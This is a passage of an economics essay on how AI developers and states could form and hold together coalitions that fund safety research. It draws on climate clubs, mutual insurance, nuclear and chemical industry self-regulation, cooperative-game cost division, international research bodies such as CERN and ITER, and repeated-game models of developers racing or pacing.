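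Members of a safety coalition may want to keep admitting others even if this adds to their costs, because an outsider's accident could harm them. A tennis club, by contrast, is no worse off if its neighbours never learn to play.

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) lists four conditions for a successful club. The members share something like a public good, each member's benefits exceed its dues, members can exclude or penalise outsiders with little loss to themselves, and nobody wants to leave. The third condition is the hardest to meet in safety research.

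In 1997 Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco proposed using a club to support a public good. Under this approach, which economists call issue linkage, countries would negotiate pollution cuts and joint research as a package, and only those that made the cuts would receive the research. A country that left would still benefit from the others' cuts but would lose access to the research.

### How much a coalition has to withhold

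In the earlier game with ten identical developers, each unit of research costs the developer that produces it 1 and gives everyone 0.3. A member of the full coalition gets 2, while a developer that leaves gets 2.7 if the other nine keep contributing. The coalition has to withhold at least 0.7 of that 2.7, or about 26%, to remove the reason to leave. A separate members-only service worth 0.7 would work equally well.

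Withholding 26% of the benefit from outsiders keeps a coalition of ten together, but the coalition would not form if members joined one at a time. An outsider facing a coalition of four would get 0.89 by staying out, even with 26% withheld, and only 0.5 by joining.

| Members already in | Share they must withhold to attract one more |
|---|---|
| 4 | 58% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 8 | 29% |
| 9 | 26% |

A developer always gives up a net 0.7 by joining, but members can withhold more research from outsiders as their number grows. A club therefore needs strong exclusion early on if it starts small, or a minimum-participation clause that delays its start until all ten developers have joined.

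Withholding 26% also leaves very little margin. If one developer left for an unrelated reason, such as bankruptcy, each of the remaining nine would get 1.7 by staying and 1.78 by leaving. Withholding 30% would be enough to keep the nine in the coalition.

### Would members really withhold safety results?

The main objection to withholding safety results is that it leaves the outsider more dangerous to the members. In the earlier example of five developers, the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 3.9% if the four members keep their methods from the fifth developer, and 2.5% if the fifth gets and uses them. If a catastrophe would cost each member $100 billion, withholding the methods costs each of them about $1.5 billion a year.

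So once the fifth developer has refused to join, the members are better off giving it the methods anyway. A developer that expects this has little reason to join. Carraro and Siniscalco's proposal has a similar problem, since a country without the cleaner technology will pollute more.

Members might carry out a threat to withhold results from outsiders if they feared that helping one outsider would encourage other members to leave. They might also have commercial reasons to withhold a technique that improves products. But the threat is least believable for the results that would prevent the most harm to others.

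One possible compromise is to give members results early. If a result stays useful for three years and its value is spread evenly over that time, a head start of about nine and a half months withholds 26% of the value from outsiders. An outsider is more dangerous during those months but not afterwards. The delay would be a bad idea for an urgent security flaw, but probably acceptable for a better way of organising tests.

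The members could also withhold something else. The best candidates are things that outsiders want and that members lose little by refusing them.

| Withheld from outsiders | Cost to members of withholding it | Who would miss it most |
|---|---|---|
| Safety results | High if the outsider is dangerous | Developers with little safety research of their own |
| Computing power | None, since members can use it themselves | Universities, small developers, poorer states |
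| Early access to models | Low, unless the outsider would have found flaws | State testing institutes, security teams |
| Access to markets | Customers lose some products | Developers that sell abroad |
| Insurance | Low, since the insurer avoids a bad risk | Developers that must carry cover |

A coalition can easily make a credible threat to withhold computing power from outsiders, but a frontier developer already buys so much that it would hardly notice losing a share in a common pool. A university or a small state might join just to get that share. However, if an outsider would have used the computing power for safety research, withholding it has some of the same drawback as withholding results.

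Early access to models would appeal to states, which could test a model and prepare their defences before its release. It is less useful for keeping rival developers together, because they would have to show one another unreleased products, and many would see that as a drawback of membership.

### Access to markets

Nordhaus tested whether trade penalties could hold a climate agreement together. Each member of his club would keep a minimum price on carbon dioxide emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He simulated 15 countries and regions under 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff, and looked for coalitions that no group of countries would gain by leaving or joining.

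| Carbon price per ton | Tariff on non-members | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0% | No region joins |
| $12.50 or $25 | About 2–3% or more | Every region joins |
| $50 | 5% or more | The club achieves over 90% of the possible gain |
| $100 | Up to 10% | Some regions always stay out |

In one example, the carbon price is $25 and the other rich countries have already joined. Without tariffs, the United States would be $8.2 billion a year worse off inside the club than outside. With a 4% tariff, it would be $44.1 billion better off inside.

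Nordhaus's tariffs avoid the problem with withholding safety results because members gain by imposing them. In his trade model, a country benefits from a small tariff because foreign sellers absorb part of it. Threats that would also hurt members, such as dissolving the agreement, can support cooperation among only a few countries.

Tariffs of this size stop working at a carbon price of $100 because a higher price makes membership more expensive without increasing the penalty for staying out. With moderate tariffs, so many regions stay out at a $100 target that the global average carbon price is lower than with a $50 target. By the same logic, a modest trade penalty might persuade a state to report AI incidents, but probably not to accept a long pause in development.

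Tariffs can invite retaliation, but Nordhaus assumes that non-members do not retaliate, and he proposes changing trade law to forbid it. This assumption matters in the American example, where $36.7 billion of the annual gain from joining comes from American tariffs on the remaining non-members. If retaliation cancelled that gain, the United States would be only $7.4 billion a year better off inside the coalition, and somewhat stronger retaliation would make it better off outside. Nordhaus also warns that tying climate policy to trade could endanger an open trading system that took decades to negotiate. He leaves out catastrophic thresholds, which could make coalitions less stable, and some AI risks may involve such thresholds.

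Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, propose that democracies form a coalition that admits AI services to its markets only if they meet verifiable safety standards. Cryptographic records would show which version of a model did a piece of work and what it did, so buyers wouldn't have to rely on another government's assurances. They propose this partly because they expect export controls on chips to become less effective as better algorithms reduce the computing power that dangerous systems need.

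The proposal is brief and includes no model of who would join. Exclusion from a large market is a much heavier penalty than a 4% tariff, so it might persuade developers to accept more expensive safety measures. But it would also do more harm to members. If their companies had come to depend on an excluded service, governments would be under pressure to make exceptions, and the excluded country might close its own market in return. Exclusion would also do little to influence a military programme or a model that anyone can download. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge part of this when they note that open models have already spread some of the potential for harm.

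The proposal also rewards safe products regardless of who did the research, so a developer could pass the tests using methods that others had paid for and published. To support a research coalition, governments would have to make certification depend on contributing as well as passing the tests, for example by requiring each developer to add its incident records to a shared database.

### A mutual insurer that pays for research

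Insurance offers a more direct way to make developers pay for research. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) proposes that governments require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes and encourage them to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. The mutual would have a reason to fund safety research because preventing accidents would save it money. Trout argues that compulsory membership would in effect force developers into a joint research venture.

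Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance per year of an insured loss of $10 billion, which is an expected loss of $100 million a year. A research programme that costs $60 million a year would cut each developer's chance of a loss by a fifth. This would save each developer $20 million a year, so none would pay for the programme alone. A mutual insurer covering all five would save $100 million, so it would gain by paying. Ignoring the insurer's other costs, each developer's annual premium would fall from $100 million to $92 million, of which $12 million would fund the research.

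However, a second insurer could undercut the mutual if it could use the results without funding the research. It could then offer cover for $80 million, and every developer would want to switch. Trout describes this problem in competitive insurance markets and therefore favours a single specialised insurer. The proposed rules would also stop a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned.

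An insurer can credibly threaten to refuse cover to a developer that won't accept inspections, because refusing protects the insurer. But the threat matters only if the developer needs the cover, and Trout does not expect such a mutual insurer to form without a legal requirement.

Trout expects an insurer to put more money into testing dangerous capabilities and controlling untrustworthy AI agents, but not into speculative new ways of building AI that are irrelevant to its policyholders' existing products. Trout also estimates that commercial insurance can cover at most about $20 billion. A mutual with that limit would save no more by preventing a $2 trillion disaster than by preventing a $20 billion one, so it would probably spend too little on the worst risks.

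Insurance can also make policyholders less careful, since someone else pays for part of the damage. Whether it reduces harm overall depends on how well the insurer monitors them. Trout finds that most of the prominent successes involve mutuals, whose members have a shared interest in preventing losses and can put pressure on one another. (Trout works for a company that insures AI, which did not fund the research.)

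### Nuclear power and chemicals

American nuclear operators already have a system much like the one Trout proposes. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the public and regulators turned against the whole industry, and operators realised that any one of them could ruin the rest. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants with help from other operators' staff, grades them, conducts research and shares good practices.

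The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) relies mainly on peer pressure, but insurance and federal regulation reinforce it. A company must belong to INPO to buy cover from the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, and INPO's inspections affect the premiums. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, can also revoke a plant's licence. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO has twice shown the regulator its own assessment of a plant, and that the regulator ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

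Insurance alone had not been enough. When the accident happened, the operators already had liability cover from an investor-owned insurer, and Congress had changed the law in 1975 so that all operators would share the cost of a very large accident after it occurred. Trout points out that they set up an effective body to police themselves only after they had been through a disaster and started paying premiums in advance to a mutual insurer.

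The American chemical industry had a similar problem with its reputation. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and polls showed that most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, a programme of six codes covering more than 100 management practices. Every member had to adopt it.

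In its early years, however, the programme had no effective sanctions. Companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress, with no outside check required. The association could expel members, but had not expelled any for failing to meet the codes. Expulsion might not have been much of a threat anyway. Jennifer Nash, who studied the environmental codes of trade associations, pointed out that firms can enjoy many of an association's benefits, such as the results of its lobbying, without belonging to it.

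King and Lenox examined whether the programme reduced pollution. They used government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. The number of participating companies in their sample rose from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996.

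Companies were more likely to take part if they had more to lose from a bad reputation, as large and well-known ones do, or if they polluted more than others in the same line of business. Economists would expect this adverse selection when a group can't keep out poor performers, who may join to make themselves look better.

After the programme began, members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. That method relies mostly on the few companies that joined late or left early. The evidence that the programme failed to speed up members' progress is therefore stronger than the evidence that it slowed them down.

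But total emissions weighted by toxicity fell by nearly half over the period, and the industry as a whole improved faster after 1990 than before. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn attention to companies outside it and pushed them to improve. Members may also have looked worse because they reported their emissions more carefully than others. The study did not cover accidents, which were the main reason for the programme.

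Comparing the two industries makes sanctions look important, but they differed in several other ways:

| | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies |
|---|---|---|
| Who checked performance | INPO's inspectors | The companies themselves |
| Possible penalties | Higher premiums, loss of cover, action by the regulator | Expulsion, which the association never used in the period |
| Number of companies | Smaller | About 180 members in a much larger industry |
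| Competition between members | Limited by regulation | Ordinary market competition |

Any of these differences could explain part of the gap. The evidence is also uneven, because King and Lenox compared members with non-members, but nobody can do the same for INPO when all American operators belong to it. INPO's good reputation rests largely on a detailed case study by the political scientist Joseph Rees, and the shock of Three Mile Island might have made operators more careful even without INPO. So the comparison supports the view that a shared reputation is not enough to make members do the work, but it cannot show how much sanctions alone would achieve.

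Frontier developers are few, like nuclear operators, but they compete at least as hard as chemical companies. Antitrust law often limits the penalties that competitors can impose on one another, and it would be an obstacle for developers as it was for the chemical association. King and Lenox suggest leaving penalties to outsiders who know enough to judge each company's performance, such as a regulator or an independent certifier. The chemical industry later moved partly in this direction. By 2002 its association had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, its spokesman said in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

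## Dividing the costs and the benefits

Penalties can discourage members from leaving a coalition, but members also care about what they pay and what they get for it. In the game with three labs, which make $14 million a year when they all cooperate, an equal split is unstable because A and B can do better without C. Many other splits would be stable, so the labs need a way to choose one.

### Two rules for choosing a division

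The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, gives each member the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the coalition could form. With n members in total and s members in group S, member i gets

φ(i) = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every group S that does not include i. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S join before i does. Three labs can join in six orders:

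| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| B, A, C | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Average | 7.17 | 4.67 | 2.17 |

This division is in the core, meaning that no group of labs could do better by leaving. Together, A and B get 11.83, but they could make only 10 without C. A and C get 9.33 and could make 7 without B, while B and C get 6.83 and could make 4 without A. Each lab also gets more than it would alone.

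The labs would probably need transfers to reach these shares. If the joint work were worth 5 to A, 5 to B and 4 to C, B would pay A 0.33 and C would pay A 1.83.

The Shapley value can be unstable when the game is not convex. Suppose leaks and delays reduce the total from 14 to 11. The core is still not empty, but the Shapley value gives A and B 9.83, so they would leave. David Schmeidler's nucleolus, from 1969, avoids this. It starts from each group's excess, which is how much more the group could make by itself than it receives:

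e(S, x) = v(S) − Σ x(i) over the members of S

The nucleolus is the division that makes the largest excess as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. It is in the core if the core is not empty.

| Total | Shapley value for A, B, C | Nucleolus for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 7.17, 4.67, 2.17 | 7.5, 4.5, 2 |
| 11 | 6.17, 3.67, 1.17 | 6.67, 3.67, 0.67 |

With a total of 11, each pair gets 0.33 more under the nucleolus than it could make without the third lab. The two rules differ here by at most half a million dollars, probably less than the error in any estimate of what the groups are worth.

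Both rules assume that everyone joins, which Grabisch and colleagues consider unrealistic for environmental treaties. They propose averaging what each member adds over only those sequences of joining and leaving that could happen. If A and B always formed the coalition and C always joined last, C would get 4 instead of 2.17. That seems a poor incentive, since every lab would want to join last.

### Four standards of fairness

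Members tend to argue about who should pay. Suppose a leading developer, a smaller developer and a state with no frontier developer share the cost of a research programme, which is $100 million a year. All figures in this example are invented.

- Their yearly revenues are $60 billion, $5 billion and $135 billion.
- The programme is worth $100 million a year to the leading developer, $50 million to the smaller one and $350 million to the state, whose people would suffer most of the harm from an accident.
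- The leading developer creates 80% of the risk and the smaller one 20%.

| Standard | Leading developer pays | Smaller developer pays | State pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $33.3 million | $33.3 million | $33.3 million |
| Ability to pay | $30 million | $2.5 million | $67.5 million |
| Benefit received | $20 million | $10 million | $70 million |
| Contribution to the risk | $80 million | $20 million | 0 |

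The leading developer does best if members share costs according to benefit, the smaller developer if they share them according to ability to pay, and the state if they share them according to risk. Each can defend its preferred rule on principle.

Equal shares are easy to administer, but they cost the smaller developer two thirds of what it gains. Dividing costs by ability to pay is also fairly easy, because companies and governments publish their accounts. But the state could reasonably object to paying most of the cost of reducing a danger that two companies create.

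Charging members by how much they benefit never costs them more than they gain, as long as the programme is worth its cost and the estimates of benefit are right. But it makes potential victims pay the parties that endanger them. Charging by risk makes those parties pay instead, and rewards developers for becoming safer. But risk is hard to measure. If the coalition used the number of incidents each developer reported, developers would have a reason to stop reporting them.

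### Paying members enough to stay

Suppose any one of the three could leave, pay nothing and still use what the other two published. The programme would be smaller, so leaving would be worth $40 million a year to the leading developer, $40 million to the smaller one and $250 million to the state. They would therefore pay at most $60 million, $10 million and $100 million, respectively, to stay.

Splitting the costs equally would drive out the smaller developer, and charging members based on risk would drive out both developers. Charging based on ability to pay would keep all three members in the coalition. Charging based on benefit would leave the smaller developer indifferent between staying and leaving.

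Another approach is to start from what members would get by leaving. Singer and Musacchio used a rule of this kind, which they took from the economist Matthew McGinty. Each member first receives its payoff from leaving, and the members then divide whatever is left. If V(S) is the coalition's total payoff and F(i) is what member i would get by leaving, the rule works when

Σ F(i) over the members of S ≤ V(S)

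In the example, the programme produces $500 million in benefits and costs $100 million, so V is $400 million. The payoffs from leaving add up to $330 million, and the surplus is $70 million. If the members divide the surplus in proportion to their benefits, the leading developer pays $46 million, the smaller one $3 million and the state $51 million. (McGinty's version divides it according to each member's ratio of benefits to costs.)

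If this condition fails, no transfers can hold the coalition together. In the earlier game, ten identical developers get 20 in total by cooperating, but each would get 2.7 by leaving, which adds up to 27. The other 7 would have to come from an outside donor, or the members would have to make leaving less attractive. In an example from Grabisch and colleagues, charging countries for leaving led to a larger stable coalition.

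A division can also satisfy the condition and still be outside the core, because two members might do better by leaving together.

A more practical problem is that each member knows best what it would get by leaving and has a reason to exaggerate it. If the leading developer convinced the others that it would get $80 million by leaving, rather than the true $40 million, its bill would fall from $46 million to $14 million. If all three exaggerated by $30 million each, their claims would add up to $420 million and the coalition would look impossible, even though all three would benefit from it.

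Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, in general, no rule can guarantee every worthwhile trade between a buyer and a seller with private valuations if taking part is voluntary and nobody else puts in money. A coalition dividing costs faces a similar problem. It can partly avoid this by basing payments on figures that members can't easily manipulate, such as national income or audited sales, but the resulting shares will correspond less closely to members' reasons for staying.

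### Do large members pay more than their share?

Without an agreed formula, the largest member may pay a disproportionate share of the cost. Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser made this argument in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966). A large ally loses more if the common defence fails, so it keeps spending after a small ally has stopped and begun to free-ride.

In the earlier model with parties of different sizes, a party twice as large as another does four times as much research when both act alone, and bears eight times the cost.

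Olson and Zeckhauser tested the idea on NATO's figures for 1964. Countries with larger economies tended to spend a larger share of them on defence, with a rank correlation of about 0.5. The United States spent around 9% and Luxembourg under 2%. But Portugal, one of the poorer members, spent more than most because it was fighting colonial wars in Africa. The American figure also included forces that had little to do with NATO. Defence budgets are therefore a rough measure of what each country contributed to the alliance.

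Later tests gave mixed results. Todd Sandler and John Forbes found in 1980 that the pattern had weakened since the late 1960s. They argued that NATO had come to depend more on conventional forces, which mainly protect the country that pays for them, and less on the American nuclear deterrent, which protected all the allies. Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer reported in 2015 that the smaller allies did free-ride on the United States, but that the smallest did not free-ride more than the others. By NATO's estimates for 2025, Poland and the three Baltic states all spent a larger share of their output on defence than the United States did.

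The countries closest to Russia get the most protection from their own military spending, which fits Sandler and Forbes's explanation. Smaller AI developers might likewise be willing to pay for shared tests they can run on their own products, but leave general research on catastrophic risks to the leading developers.

### How four research bodies divide the bill

| | How members' shares are set | Largest contributor |
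|---|---|---|
| CERN | National income | Germany, 20.4% in 2026 |
| ITER | Fixed percentages | Europe, 45.6% of construction |
| Halden | A large host share, with other participants paying the rest | Norway, about 35% |
| SEMATECH | Sales, within limits | US government, about half |

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, charges its member states mainly according to their ability to pay. Under the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), each state's contribution depends on its average net national income over the three most recent years for which statistics are available. The member states can vote to cap the largest shares or reduce those of poorer members. According to CERN's *Scale of the annual contributions of the Member States for 2026*, Germany owes 252 million Swiss francs and Estonia 2.1 million, out of a total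 of 1.23 billion.

A state that joins CERN late also has to pay towards equipment the others have already bought, and this money reduces the others' bills. Members can make exceptions for hardship. CERN excused Ukraine, an associate member, from its entire 2026 contribution of only about 1 million francs, and the full members covered the gap in proportion to their shares.

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. According to ITER Organization's *ITER Members*, Europe pays 45.6% of the construction costs, and China, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and the United States pay 9.1% each. Once the reactor is running, Europe's share is due to fall to 34%, with the United States and Japan paying 13% each and the other four 10% each. Europe, as the host, therefore pays extra mainly during construction, when its own builders and factories are getting much of the work.

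ITER's members deliver about nine tenths of their construction contributions in kind, as finished components, systems or buildings, but the mix can differ greatly in a single year. ITER Organization's *2024 Financial Report* (2025) records €386 million in cash contributions and €216 million in kind.

Manufacturing costs vary a lot between countries, so ITER assigns each component a value in its own unit of account. If a component earns a credit of 100, a member that makes it for 70 keeps the difference, and one that spends 200 gets no extra credit. The ITER Organization's workshop slides, *ITER Status of In-Kind Procurement* (2015), state that members do not report their actual costs, which may be several times the credited value. The official percentages are shares of the agreed value, so they may differ a lot from shares of actual spending.

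An AI coalition could use a similar system for staff time, incident records or access to unreleased models. Fixing the credit for each contribution in advance would stop a developer from inflating its costs. It would also tempt the developer to deliver the cheapest version that qualified, so someone would have to check the quality.

The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the OECD group of mostly rich countries, organises joint research on reactor safety. The NEA's *Nuclear Safety Research Joint Projects* counts close to 60 completed projects in which the interested countries shared the costs. One of the oldest, at the Halden research reactor in Norway, began in 1958. *The Halden Reactor Project*, by IFE, the Norwegian institute that ran it, reports that participating countries renewed the programme every three years.

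A generous host can make a project easier to start, but the other members then depend on it. The Norwegian institute that hosted the Halden reactor closed it permanently in June 2018 because of technical and financial problems, according to OECD NEA's *Halden Reactor Project*. The NEA set up a framework called FIDES II to continue such tests at facilities in several countries instead of one.

The OECD NEA's *Agreement on the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency Framework for Irradiation Experiments II* (FIDES II) commits every party to a fixed sum, which can change only if all of them agree. Parties with a special interest in an experiment also form a core group, which proposes the experiment and contributes extra money or services. An AI coalition could likewise pay for basic tests from a common fund, with developers paying extra for particular tests they want.

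SEMATECH, the American chipmakers' consortium, charged each member 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with sales of $50 million paid 2%, one with $500 million paid 1%, and one with $3 billion paid 0.5%. The cap made membership more attractive to the largest companies, whose participation mattered most, but the minimum burdened small ones.

Matching funds from the federal government made research cheaper for members, but such funds do not necessarily attract more members. In the game with ten identical developers, paying half the cost of each unit of research would affect membership in the same way as doubling the benefit. The stable coalition would shrink from four developers to two, and total research would fall by half. A government could avoid this by paying only if a minimum number of developers took part.

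### What members get back

CERN has to publish its results or make them generally available, so a state doesn't need to join to read them. The NEA's joint projects usually keep results private for three years after a project ends. After that, people at organisations in NEA member countries can request them. This three-year head start is much longer than the nine and a half months that would keep ten developers in a coalition in the earlier example.

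All ITER members, including the six that each pay 9.1% of construction, have access to all of its results. *The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property* (Takano, 2016) distinguishes knowledge that a member brought to the project from knowledge that the project generated, since different rules can apply to each. Members license intellectual property to one another free of charge for publicly funded fusion research, but not necessarily for commercial use. Without a similar distinction, an AI developer might hesitate to join a project for fear of losing control of techniques it already owned.

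Coalition members can care as much about where the work is done as about its results. The ITER Organization's *FAQs* acknowledges that splitting production among members made the project considerably more complex. The members accepted this because each wanted to prepare its own industry and scientists to build a fusion power plant later.

ITER's members also used work as compensation. Europe and Japan both wanted to host the reactor, and Japan gave way after Europe offered it concessions. According to the European Commission, each side would contribute €339 million to joint research in Japan. Europe also agreed to let Japanese suppliers provide components worth about 10% of construction costs out of Europe's share, to accept more Japanese staff, and to support a Japanese candidate for director-general.

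CERN measures how evenly it spreads its purchases by dividing each state's share of supply contracts by its share of the budget. It calls a state "poorly balanced" if the result is below 1. CERN's *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* lists only 7 of the 25 member states as well balanced for the year from March 2026. The seven include France and Switzerland, which host the laboratory, but not Germany or the United Kingdom. One state can get more than its share only if others get less, so a rule guaranteeing every state a full return would leave no room to choose the best supplier.

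Members also have to decide who sets the research agenda. At CERN each state has one vote in the Council, whatever it pays. The parties to FIDES II try to reach consensus, but if they fail, most decisions need the approval of parties that provide at least two thirds of the common fund.

These rules would give different results in the $100 million example, where the stabilising payments were $46 million, $3 million and $51 million. If votes were weighted by payment and decisions needed a two-thirds majority, the leading developer and the state could each block any decision, and the smaller developer would have no influence. With one vote each and a simple majority, the smaller developer and the state could outvote the leading developer and spend its money on tests it considered useless.

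CERN combines the two approaches for some decisions. According to the cover of its *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year* (2026), the Finance Committee could recommend the report only if a majority of the states voting supported it and those supporters paid at least 51% of contributions. Germany, the United Kingdom and France together pay 48.5%, so they would need a fourth state, such as Norway, to block a recommendation that all the others supported.

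Unlike research results, computing power used by one member is unavailable to the others, but it can be a better form of payment than cash. Suppose a coalition can buy chip time for $2 an hour, while a university would have to pay $3. The coalition can then spend $2 million to give the university chip time that would have cost the university $3 million.

A coalition might reserve time on its chips for safety research, but a developer that had already planned such research could run it there and use its own chips for capability research. This is much less of a concern with a university or a state testing institute that isn't training frontier models.

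## Broken promises and withdrawal over time

Even a fair division of costs depends on members keeping their promises in later years, when another developer may be in the lead or a new government in office. A member can let the others down in four ways.

| Failure | Example | How visible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing less than promised | A developer lends five researchers instead of ten | Missed payments show at once, missing staff time later |
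| Holding back the best results | A developer shares routine tests but not the one that found the worst flaw | Almost invisible, since the others don't know what to ask for |
| Using shared material against its source | A rival uses a report of a weakness to attack the model | The harm may be obvious, but its origin is hard to trace |
| Leaving | A state announces its withdrawal | Public, often with advance notice |

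Withdrawal attracts the most attention, but the remaining members can at least adjust to it. A developer that stays but withholds its best results can keep receiving everyone else's for years.

Unpaid dues are easier to deal with because both sides can agree on the amount. The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international physics laboratory near Moscow, suspended Uzbekistan's full participation in 2015 over a debt. Tashkent Times reported that Uzbekistan had since paid more than 60% of it and would pay the rest over 20 years.

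### When repetition is enough

Suppose two developers can share research every year. If both share, each gets 3. If only one shares, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. If neither shares, each gets 1. If they interact for only one year, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and neither shares. If they expect to deal with each other again, each can use a strategy called a grim trigger, sharing for as long as the other does and stopping for good after any breach.

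The discount factor, δ, is what a payoff of 1 next year is worth today. Sharing every year is worth 3/(1 − δ). Cheating brings 5 this year and 1 in every later year. Sharing is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. Cooperation can last if each developer values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's.

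The relationship might also end, for example because one developer goes bankrupt. If it ends with probability h each year, the developers multiply next year's payoff by δ(1 − h), where δ is their discount factor. If δ is 0.9, cooperation fails once h exceeds about 44%.

A known end date is a bigger problem in theory. Nobody can punish cheating in the last year, so both developers cheat then. Neither then has a reason to cooperate in the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. But Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker found in 1986 that experienced players of repeated games with a known end usually cooperated until shortly before the end, though they began to cheat earlier as they gained practice.

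Some people argue that repeated interaction can't stop AI developers from cheating, because the first to gain a decisive lead would no longer need to fear retaliation. How much this matters depends on whether cheating helps a developer gain that lead. If each year there is a 20% chance that someone gains one and the relationship ends, whatever the two developers do, the developers weight next year's payoff by 0.72, which is still well above 0.5.

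Now suppose that cheating for a year gives a developer a probability w of gaining a lead worth 10 a year from then on. Without the lead, it gets the usual 1 a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, sharing is worth 30 and cheating is worth 14 + 81w, so cooperation fails once w exceeds about 20%.

The argument from decisive leads applies mainly to agreements to slow down, because breaking one might produce a decisive lead, while withholding a safety test is unlikely to.

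### Punishments that nobody wants to carry out

A grim trigger also hurts the developer that uses it, whose payoff falls from 3 a year to 1. After a breach, both sides would gain by forgiving it and cooperating again. Economists call this renegotiation, and the threat is weaker if developers expect it.

In the example, a cheater gains an extra 2 at once and loses 2 in each year without cooperation. With a discount factor of 0.9, a one-year punishment is a loss of only 1.8 in today's terms, so a party that expects forgiveness after a year will cheat. A two-year punishment is a loss of 3.4, which is enough to deter cheating. But after the first year, both sides would again be better off ending the punishment, so a cheater has reason to doubt that the second year will happen.

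A punishment is more believable if the punisher gains from it. In 1989 Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin, and separately Eric van Damme, showed that such punishments can sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Here, the cheater could be punished by having to share its research for a year while the victim withheld its own. The cheater would get 0 that year and the victim 5, so the victim would have no reason to forgive early. The cheater would lose 2.7 in today's terms, more than it gained by cheating. It would still accept the punishment, because refusing would bring it only 1 and delay the return to cooperation.

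Withholding safety results from a member that breaks its promises could make its models more dangerous, just as withholding them from an outsider could. A safety coalition would do better to make the member pay extra or lend computing power for a year.

### Two firms that can slow down

In those examples, cheating changes profits but not the risk of a disaster. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that share this risk. At any moment, each firm can choose any speed of development from a complete stop to full speed. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed fraction g of full speed.

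A disaster cannot happen while the more advanced firm stays at or below the safety threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both firms' profits. The hazard, or rate of disasters, stays level or rises as the firm moves further above the threshold. Each unit of a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and each unit of its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate, β. A firm that races always goes at full speed, while a firm that paces moves exactly as fast as the threshold.

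Fudenberg and Koh first looked at strategies that depend only on where the two firms and the threshold now stand. They found three ranges of hazard. (If the hazard varies, they convert it into the constant hazard that makes racing equally profitable.)

| Hazard | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
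| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing regardless of the rival |

As an invented example, suppose a year at full speed raises a firm's own profit by 40% and lowers its rival's by 30%, and safety advances at half of full speed. The limits are then annual hazards of 5% and 20%.

If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profit grows 5 percentage points a year faster, so a hazard below 5% doesn't deter them. A firm that slows down alone gives up 20 points of growth, but if it is ahead, it can remove the danger by itself until its rival catches up. If the hazard is above 20%, slowing down is worthwhile for the leading firm even if its rival never does.

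Between the limits, each firm does best to race if it expects the other to race, much as in a stag hunt. In one of the paper's numerical examples, though, a leader facing a rival that always races would lose only about 1.5% of its expected profits by pacing until the rival caught up.

Firms can sustain pacing with a grim trigger, under which both race forever after any breach. In the middle range, both firms would rather return to pacing than carry out this threat, so they have a reason to renegotiate. In the paper's other pacing strategy, a firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, and then both pace. The follower gains while the leader loses its advantage, so the follower has no reason to end the catch-up early. But the leader will wait for its rival only if safety isn't too far behind, and otherwise it keeps racing.

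Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can develop a model internally before its rival sees it, the firm can build a lead that it keeps after the rival responds. With the figures above and a discount rate of 15%, pacing at a hazard of 10% a year holds if firms can hide their progress for no more than about three years and four months. At a hazard of 6%, the longest delay that pacing can survive is about eight months. Pacing can survive any delay if the hazard is above the upper limit in the table, and it fails even without secrecy if the hazard is below the lower limit. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator such as METR follow their internal research.

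The model takes the speed of safety progress as given, but a research coalition would try to raise it. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed instead of 50%, the limits in the example would fall to 2% and 8%, so pacing would be possible at lower hazards. In Gan's race model, by contrast, better safety research led developers to race faster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress also reduces the growth that firms give up by waiting for it.

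### An agreement enforced by chips

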